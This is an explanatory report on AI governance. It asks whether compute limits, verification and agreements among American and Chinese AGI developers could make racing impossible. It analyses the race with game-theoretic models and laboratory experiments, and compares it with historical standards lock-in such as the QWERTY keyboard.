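# Could Coordination Among AGI Developers Make Racing Technically Impossible?

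## What would it mean for an AI race to become impossible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Companies in the United States and China are spending heavily to build such systems. Many researchers think this work is dangerous enough that it should be slowed or stopped. The standard objection is that stopping would put a developer at too great a disadvantage if a rival continued. This assumes that the rival could continue and would benefit from doing so. If developers and governments reached a point after which nobody could usefully race, the objection would no longer hold.

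Researchers do not agree on where AGI begins. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it breaks down into ten abilities that psychologists already test in people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring an AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. A system could pass the lower bar years before it passed the higher one. This gap would be a serious problem for an agreement not to build AGI. Most proposals instead limit computing power, which is easier to measure.

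### How developers train and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, developers first gather and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data to the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then refine the model on chosen examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

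Running a finished model is called inference, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the figures at 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model and a single cluster of a few chips to run it. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.) But a company with a billion users runs many copies at once. Developers also get better answers to hard problems by having a model work through many intermediate steps, which uses more computing power per request.

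So both stages need large numbers of chips. The research institute Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million and Anthropic's at 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. Over that year, OpenAI used about half of its capacity for research and training and the rest to serve users.

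AI researchers call the computing power used to train and run AI "compute". One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP, which is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each and by the time they run. If an H100 chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, roughly 40% of its rated speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common for this work, a hundred thousand of them perform 4×10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, which produced xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At the assumed speed, a hundred thousand H100s would take a little under five months to perform that many operations, while sixteen would take more than two thousand years.

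### Who is racing at the end of 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. China, by contrast, has dozens of developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and newcomers come from unexpected industries. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released a strong model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

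Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to train their models on the outputs of American ones. The gap in hardware is larger than the gap in results, with the United States having roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

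Whether all this amounts to a race depends on motive. Racing means advancing AI capability as fast as possible for fear that a rival will get there first. A company that hurries because customers pay for better products is not racing in this sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four beliefs behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would let its holder dominate everyone else, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that control, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. In July 2025 they doubted that a race in the strict sense had begun, though they saw political rhetoric moving that way.

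Some developers write openly about their fear that rivals will overtake them if they slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for going slower, but says American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since any longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and objects that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough.

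### Four things "impossible" can mean

"Coordination threshold" here means the point beyond which no developer can gain by racing, or none is able to race. It is not an established term, but two published ideas come near it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how harmful a loss of control over superintelligence must be before pausing becomes a state's best choice. Barnett describes a "point of no return" in the opposite direction, beyond which governments can no longer restrain AI even if they want to.

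The definition joins two very different conditions with "or," and people who call racing impossible may mean any of four situations.

Racing may not be in anyone's interest. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both become convinced that nobody can control a superintelligence, so whoever builds one first is ruined along with everyone else. Each would then hold back for its own sake. A treaty between them would be a self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that each party keeps, without an outside authority, because keeping it serves that party better than breaking it. But both would still have their chips and engineers, so if either government later decided that control was feasible, it could start work immediately.

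Racing may instead be impossible to hide. This depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. If each side kept inspectors in the other's data centres, a government that moved 50,000 chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model would have to expect its rival to find out within days. That prospect may well be enough to remove the incentive to race, because the rival would resume its own work at once, but it does not physically prevent racing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not stop open ones. For those, they turn to export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of the offending project.

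A third possibility is that a would-be racer cannot get the means. A country might have the money, researchers and will to race but be unable to buy enough chips or build the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would try to bring this about through training thresholds, which are limits, usually in FLOP, above which a training run is banned or needs a licence. Their draft prohibits any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit. The training run for Grok 4 used 500 times that limit, and the run for DeepSeek-R1, a much cheaper Chinese model, used about four times the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025)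 reports disagreement over what should count towards the total. Some would count only pre-training, while others would add post-training and inference.

Existing export controls are a weaker form of this arrangement. According to 80,000 Hours, only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China. The controls have slowed Chinese developers but have not taken away their means to race. These developers have rented American chips in other countries, bought graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, and obtained some chips from smugglers.

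Finally, one leader may be so far ahead that racing is pointless for everybody else. Suppose a company's models take over its AI research and improve so fast that the gap widens every month. Its rivals may still own chips and train models, but nothing they build will arrive in time to matter. At the extreme, the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and could forbid them to build anything. This requires no agreement, and the excluded parties would not have chosen it. An American lead of seven months is plainly too small to have this effect, since Chinese developers have not given up.

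Technical exclusion means that a would-be racer lacks the physical or technical means to race, even if it wants to. A useful test is whether a government that suddenly decided to race could start at once. If racing is only against its interests or impossible to hide, the government could start and accept the consequences, so racing remains physically possible. A government without chips would first have to acquire a chip industry, which may take many years. The case of a follower far behind the leader is less clear-cut, because the follower may have working data centres. It still counts as technical exclusion because the follower has no means of catching up and cannot gain them just by deciding to race.

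### What a claim of technical lock-in has to assume

Lock-in is a situation that has become very hard or impossible to leave, even for those who would prefer a different one. Technical lock-in would be lasting technical exclusion. Most proposals for achieving it start from compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why. Frontier AI needs enormous amounts of compute. Large data centres are hard to hide, and authorities can count chips and withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Chip production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

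A lock-in built on compute can hold only if seven conditions are met. Scher et al. and Barnett discuss them all, though not as a single list.

1. Compute stays necessary. Building a dangerous system continues to take thousands of specialised chips, and no new approach gets there with a small fraction of them.
2. Authorities can trace the chips, both those already sold and each new one as it leaves the factory. The absolute number of missing chips is what counts here. A racer needs only enough for one large run, however small a share of the world's stock that may be.
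3. Inspectors can check what the chips are doing. In particular they can tell training from inference, even when the owner of the chips is trying to deceive them.
4. Methods improve slowly enough. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability, gradually brings dangerous systems within reach of runs below the threshold. The parties must be able to lower the threshold, or restrict the research, before that happens.
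5. No dangerous model is already loose. Weights are a file that people can copy, and those of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once such a file has spread, limits on training do nothing about it. The same goes for a model that is harmless in itself but able to do AI research well enough to produce a dangerous successor.
6. The arrangement covers every state capable of racing. If the United States and China stopped and nobody else did, the next closest developer would eventually reach the point where they had left off. Scher and colleagues guess that this would take a couple of years.
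7. Violations meet a credible response. Governments must expect that others will detect a violation and then act on it, whether through sanctions or, in extreme cases, by force.

These assumptions are linked. If methods improve quickly, for example, a dangerous training run needs fewer chips, so authorities have to trace smaller clusters, of which there are many more, and inspectors have more sites to visit. If a state refuses inspection, its rivals are left unsure about its chips and about any secret research that might let it do more with them.

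## When does holding back serve each developer's own interest?

Whether an agreement between the United States and China could hold without outside enforcement depends on what each would gain by racing while the other held back. Researchers study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of the argument about AI can be reduced to two small games in which two countries choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to country 1, then to country 2.

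| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If country 2 holds back, country 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If country 2 races, country 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, when they would each get 6 if both held back. A treaty does not change these numbers, so each government would sign it and then break it unless it expected a punishment not included in the table.

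| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second game is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each country does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both countries hold back, and in the other, both race. Both prefer the first, but a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result in the table. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

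A race leaves both countries worse off in both tables, so knowing that everyone would lose from one is not enough to tell which game they are in. The games differ in whether a country does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. In the first table it does, so restraint needs outside enforcement or some prospect of later retaliation. In the second it does not, so an agreement can enforce itself once each side is confident enough that the other will hold back.

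### What decides which game it is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first formal account of an AI race. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information can also add to the danger, because a team that knows how close its rivals are may have more reason to cut corners.

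Later work changed two of that model's assumptions. The first is that each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can respond to what a rival does. The second is that the harm from a disaster can never exceed the benefit of winning, which rules out much of what worries people about superintelligence.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a simpler model that can produce either of the two tables. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one or other of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. If both proceed at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

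Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than the cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt. The tables above use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the gain is 2. The cost is 1 in the first table and 4 in the second. So despite the report's title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger is small relative to the prize. In a stag hunt, holding back serves a country's interest if it believes the probability that its rival will also hold back is at least the gain divided by the cost. That threshold is 50% in the second table and would be only 10% if the cost were 20.

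RAND's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates, so a country whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium, however great the danger. The second is that somebody builds AGI even if both countries hold back, so the model describes going slower rather than stopping.

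The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead treats restraint as not building at all. If neither side builds, nothing changes, but a side that builds alone either wins or causes a catastrophe for everyone. Racing alone is worse than a mutual pause when the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D the harm of catastrophe. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10% makes the game a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, any risk above 1% does. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody can lose to a rival who has stopped. One reader objected that a leader might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If that made winning as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold would rise to 50%.

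Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put their own survival first, as that case assumes, they conclude that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. But a decisive military advantage also widens the gap between A and B in RAND's formula. Such an advantage would therefore increase both the danger of racing and the temptation to race, and the assumption alone is not enough to determine which increases more.

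Cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly, do not know when the game will end and care enough about the future to fear retaliation. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game, so Abraham and colleagues add a fixed chance that it arrives in each round. Suppose that two countries in the first table agree to hold back, and that each will race for good once it sees the other racing. A country that breaks the agreement gets 7 if AGI arrives before its rival responds and 5 if AGI arrives later. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, breaking the agreement is worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2 on average, while keeping it is worth 6. Breaking it is worth more only when the chance exceeds 50%.

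A round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice the violation and respond. An agreement that holds while AGI is decades away could therefore fail when AGI is months away, even if nobody's values have changed. The calculation also leaves out what countries earn before AGI arrives. If faster development brings better products and more revenue, holding back becomes harder to sustain.

In a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeated play, destabilising new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks, such as misuse and misalignment, that build up over time.

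### How bad must a loss of control be?

Roussel and colleagues calculate where the boundaries between such games lie. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing to superintelligence. Their payoffs depend on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing the race safely is as good as winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything (a premise that many researchers doubt).
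- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how easily chance can overturn a lead.
- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the value of winning safely. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Each state then has two thresholds. Above its cooperation threshold, the cost of losing control is high enough that it will pause if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral break threshold, it will pause even if its rival races. If q is the risk from racing and L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, the thresholds are:

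- cooperation: C = (W/q)(1 − e^(−q/σ))L − 1
- unilateral break: C = ((1 − q)W/q)(e^(q/σ) − 1)L − 1

For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 is Trust, a stag hunt in which it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race. Above 8.9 is Safe Harmony, where both states pause whatever each expects the other to do.

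The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state has a clear lead. The frontrunner is then secure enough to pause, while the laggard thinks it can win only by cutting corners. If Δ is 0.2, the frontrunner would win about 88% of races in which both states made the same choice, and Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. A larger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

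Lowering the stakes of the race helps a great deal. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 brings them down to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to secure victory. In practice, governments' choices depend on how bad they believe a loss of control would be (C). Roussel and colleagues argue that C has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but a government can sign a declaration without giving up anything it values, so they are weak evidence that C has passed 1.6 in Washington or Beijing.

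The 15% figure has weak support. Roussel and colleagues point to surveys in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This is a share of respondents, from which no particular probability follows. The researchers were also judging advanced AI in general, whereas the model needs to know how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. The formulas make it easy to try other values for evenly matched states, keeping W at 1 and σ at 0.1:

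| Risk of catastrophe from racing | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In this model, a more dangerous race makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but a lone pause much harder. This is because the model uses one number for both danger and speed, so a state that accepts twice the risk also gains twice the boost. If racing always brought the same boost as in the 15% case, both thresholds would fall as the risk rose from 5% to 30%, the first from 6.8 to 0.3 and the second from 32 to 3. Nobody knows how much speed a developer gains by neglecting safety, and that gain affects these results as much as the level of risk does.

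The model also makes pausing look better by assuming that a pause removes the danger completely and that one of the two states still ends up with a safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might leave both states without a safe superintelligence and unsure whether the danger had passed.

### Companies that can slow down and speed up

Companies can change pace at any time, so a single choice between racing and pausing describes them poorly. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to "pace the frontier", the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models companies that adjust their speed continuously. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

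Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends all their profits. Stopping does not remove this risk, because existing models remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

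A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. "Pacing" means that two level firms advance together at speed g, exactly along the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and the safety threshold currently stand. They summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is simply the yearly disaster rate if that rate is constant above the threshold. There are three regions:

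- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms in all circumstances is not.

Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Each firm's profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both pace. Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points of annual growth but brings the risk of losing everything. Once the hazard of that loss reaches 10% a year, the firms do at least as well by pacing together.

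Racing nevertheless remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 25%. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up half of α, or 25 points of growth, rather than the 10 points, because its rival does not slow down with it. Slowing alone therefore benefits the firm only if the hazard is above 25%. Between 10% and 25%, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither gains by pacing alone.

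Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But firms that are already too far above the safety threshold may not slow down. Suppose the hazard is 20% a year and firms discount future profits by 30% a year (the model requires a rate above 20% here). Two equally advanced firms above the threshold will then stop and wait only if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, they do better by racing on despite the hazard.

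So far each firm can see the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which a firm's new capability brings it no profit and its rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival paces at half speed builds up a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Once the rival finds out, it can race too, but it can never close the gap, since both firms have the same maximum speed. The prospect of retaliation still deters cheating, but less so the longer the lag. With the same numbers as before, the model gives these results:

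| Disaster rate per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Pacing is not an equilibrium |
| 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 | No lag |
| 12% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8 months |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 22 months |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 years |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5.0 | Any lag |

The values are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit. At 10%, pacing is an equilibrium only if each firm sees the other's progress immediately. At 12%, both firms clearly prefer pacing together, but pacing is not an equilibrium if they can hide their progress for a year. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies would benefit from letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

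In the 2013 model, knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous, because each team chose only once and learning that a rival was close could only push it to take more risks. Here the same knowledge makes restraint possible, because firms can change course and each knows that the other will punish any cheating it sees.

Pacing could be harder for real firms than the model suggests, because in the model profits simply grow with capability and no firm wins a prize for reaching AGI first. A large prize would make secret racing more tempting. Pacing could also be easier, because a disaster in the model costs firms only their own profits. If their owners also cared about harming everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

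### A pact that needs the laggard to stay dangerous

The leader could offer the laggard something in exchange for staying out of the race, instead of asking both sides to slow down. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines a pact modelled on the bargain that gave countries civilian nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

Two states make discoveries in basic AI at random. One of these discoveries, nobody knows which, will lead to a transformative AI that benefits its owner and harms the other state. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends for good and both states go back to competing.

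The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. The leader no longer has to fear that the laggard will overtake it. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Whether both sides accept the pact depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race. At three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. If the penalty for losing the race drops from 4 to 1 and everything else stays the same, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader has less to fear from a race. Higher stakes therefore help cooperation in this example, whereas they hurt it in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

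Paying the laggard in money can fail where sharing technology succeeds. A laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind every year, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so the two may never make a deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

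The pact therefore depends on racing staying possible. Taking away the laggard's chips would also remove the leader's reason to share anything with the laggard. A government that wanted both a self-enforcing bargain and technical exclusion would have to choose one or find another way to guarantee that the leader kept its promises. The pact ends the race, but the leader continues the development that makes the race dangerous and, if the pact lasts, reaches transformative AI first.

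### How people behave in laboratory races

Game theory describes what players would do if they calculated correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played one of two companies competing for technological supremacy.

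In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and earned more that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

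From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices.

The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponents' choices. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind makes people less safe. After a round in which both had played safely, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to an unsafe choice, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both patterns came from exploring the data after the original predictions had failed, and neither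 quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in the analysis planned beforehand.

The payoffs also imply two risk cutoffs, which Fernández Domingos and Han calculated rather than observed. They assume an average game of nine rounds and players who either always play safe or never do. Two safe players expect 59 points each. An unsafe player facing a safe one expects 121.6 points if no setback occurs, so safe play is the best reply to safe play only if the maximum risk is above 0.515. Against an unsafe opponent, a safe player expects 5.4 points, while an unsafe player expects 68 if no setback occurs, so unsafe play is the best reply until the maximum risk reaches 0.921. Between the two cutoffs the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice.

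These risks are much higher than those in the other models because a setback ruins only the player who suffers it. The lower cutoff disappears once players can copy each other, because someone who makes one unsafe choice at the start and then copies a safe opponent wins by half a step at very little risk. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium in the simplified game is to start safely and then copy the opponent. Even at that risk, real players chose unsafe development more than half the time, although two players who always did so would expect only about 7 points each.

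Experiments on climate change come closer to a shared disaster. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people decide how much of their own money to put into a common pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost a large sum. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but when they knew only that it lay somewhere within a wide range, contributions collapsed and groups almost always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could still avoid the loss if the range was narrow enough.

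The two tables at the start of this section show why. If everyone knows the threshold and the others have contributed almost enough, one person's contribution decides whether the group escapes. Each person then does best by contributing if the others do, as in a stag hunt. If nobody knows the threshold, each contribution only slightly improves the group's odds, but the contributor loses the full amount, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

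AI looks more like the second case, since nobody knows at what level of capability a system would escape control, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety threshold is. Although Roussel and colleagues found that uncertainty about who would win a race can encourage restraint, developers may stop holding back if they don't know where the danger begins.

### Where real governments and companies differ

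There are no reliable figures for most of the quantities in these models, including the yearly risk of an AI disaster, the value of being first and the speed a company gains by neglecting safety. In the models, restraint becomes possible above a certain level of risk, but we cannot use them to tell whether the actual risk is above that level.

Governments may also disagree about the danger, though Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see it the same way. Suppose the United States believes the risk is large, as in the second table, and China believes it is small, as in the first. China will race whatever the United States does, so the best American response is to race as well. One government that thinks the risk is small is therefore enough to prevent restraint.

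Most of the models also have only two players. With several rivals, Anthropic might be confident in each one and still doubt that all of them will hold back. If each of ten rivals independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. With twenty rivals, it is about 36%.

A state is also not a single player. An American president faces an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about risks that will take a decade to appear. Officials, generals and company executives each have their own interests, and the decision they reach together may not be the best one for the country. The volunteers in the AI race experiment were playing online for a few pounds, so their choices cannot show how such people would act if they believed their country's survival was at stake. The volunteers also had no way to negotiate, inspect each other or sign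 a treaty.

Finally, in several of these models, racing and restraint are both stable under a wide range of conditions, and the mathematics does not determine which will occur. If developers are already racing, each can be acting sensibly given what the others are doing, even if all would prefer to slow down. To move from racing to restraint, they would have to change course at about the same time, and each would need good reason to believe that the others were doing so.

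## How did standards and platforms become dominant, and how firmly did they bind?

Large groups have often settled on one of several competing options, and hardly anyone then wanted to leave it. This happened with keyboards, video recorders, computer networks and railway tracks, sometimes without a plan. If AI developers could settle on restraint in the same way, nobody would have to enforce it.

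Economists use three ideas to explain such outcomes. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway benefits more from a gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same one. Switching costs are the money or time a user must spend to leave, such as buying new equipment or learning a new skill. Critical mass is the level of adoption beyond which a product keeps attracting users without further help.

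Network effects make choosing a standard resemble a stag hunt with many players, so people may keep using one standard even if they would all prefer another.

### A model of two competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how small accidents can decide which technology reaches critical mass. In his model, users arrive one at a time and choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them.

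Suppose two technologies, A and B, have two equally common types of user. One type values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. A user who prefers B will choose A once A has over 20 more adopters than B, because those extra adopters add more than the 2 points by which the user prefers B.

Until one technology is 21 users ahead, all users choose their own favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if by the toss of a coin. Sooner or later one technology gets 21 users ahead. From then on, both types of user choose it, and the other technology never gains another user. From a level start, this takes 441 arrivals on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. A head start of only 10 users raises A's chance to 74%, even if millions of people eventually adopt the winner.

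A government could reverse the outcome cheaply only while A's lead was small. A subsidy of just over 1 per user would bring back those who prefer B when A leads by 30, but it would have to exceed 98 when A leads by 1,000. Arthur therefore concluded that taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in.

The worse technology can also win. Suppose each adopter adds 0.15 to the value of B but still only 0.1 to the value of A. With 1,000 adopters, B would be worth about 50 more to everybody than A would be with the same number. But A can win if enough of the people who prefer it happen to arrive first.

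Nobody in this example plans ahead. A company that owned B could give it away until it had enough users, and a group of users could agree to switch together. Arthur's supporters and critics disagree mainly about how much such foresight matters in practice.

### The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over path dependence

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent six years rearranging the keys, trying to stop the metal typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 but sold few machines. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) estimates that there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines with no typebars to jam soon appeared, some with a layout that David considers more sensible. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving towards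 QWERTY, and over the next decade the main makers of those rival machines began offering it too.

David attributes this to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, while typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers changed their machines. Nobody planned the result, which took roughly twenty years from Remington's first model.

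In the 1930s, August Dvorak patented a keyboard layout that he said was faster and easier to learn. A wartime experiment by the US Navy seemed to show that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days, but hardly anyone switched. David concluded that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. QWERTY became the best-known example of path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including accidents, and not just the merits of the options.

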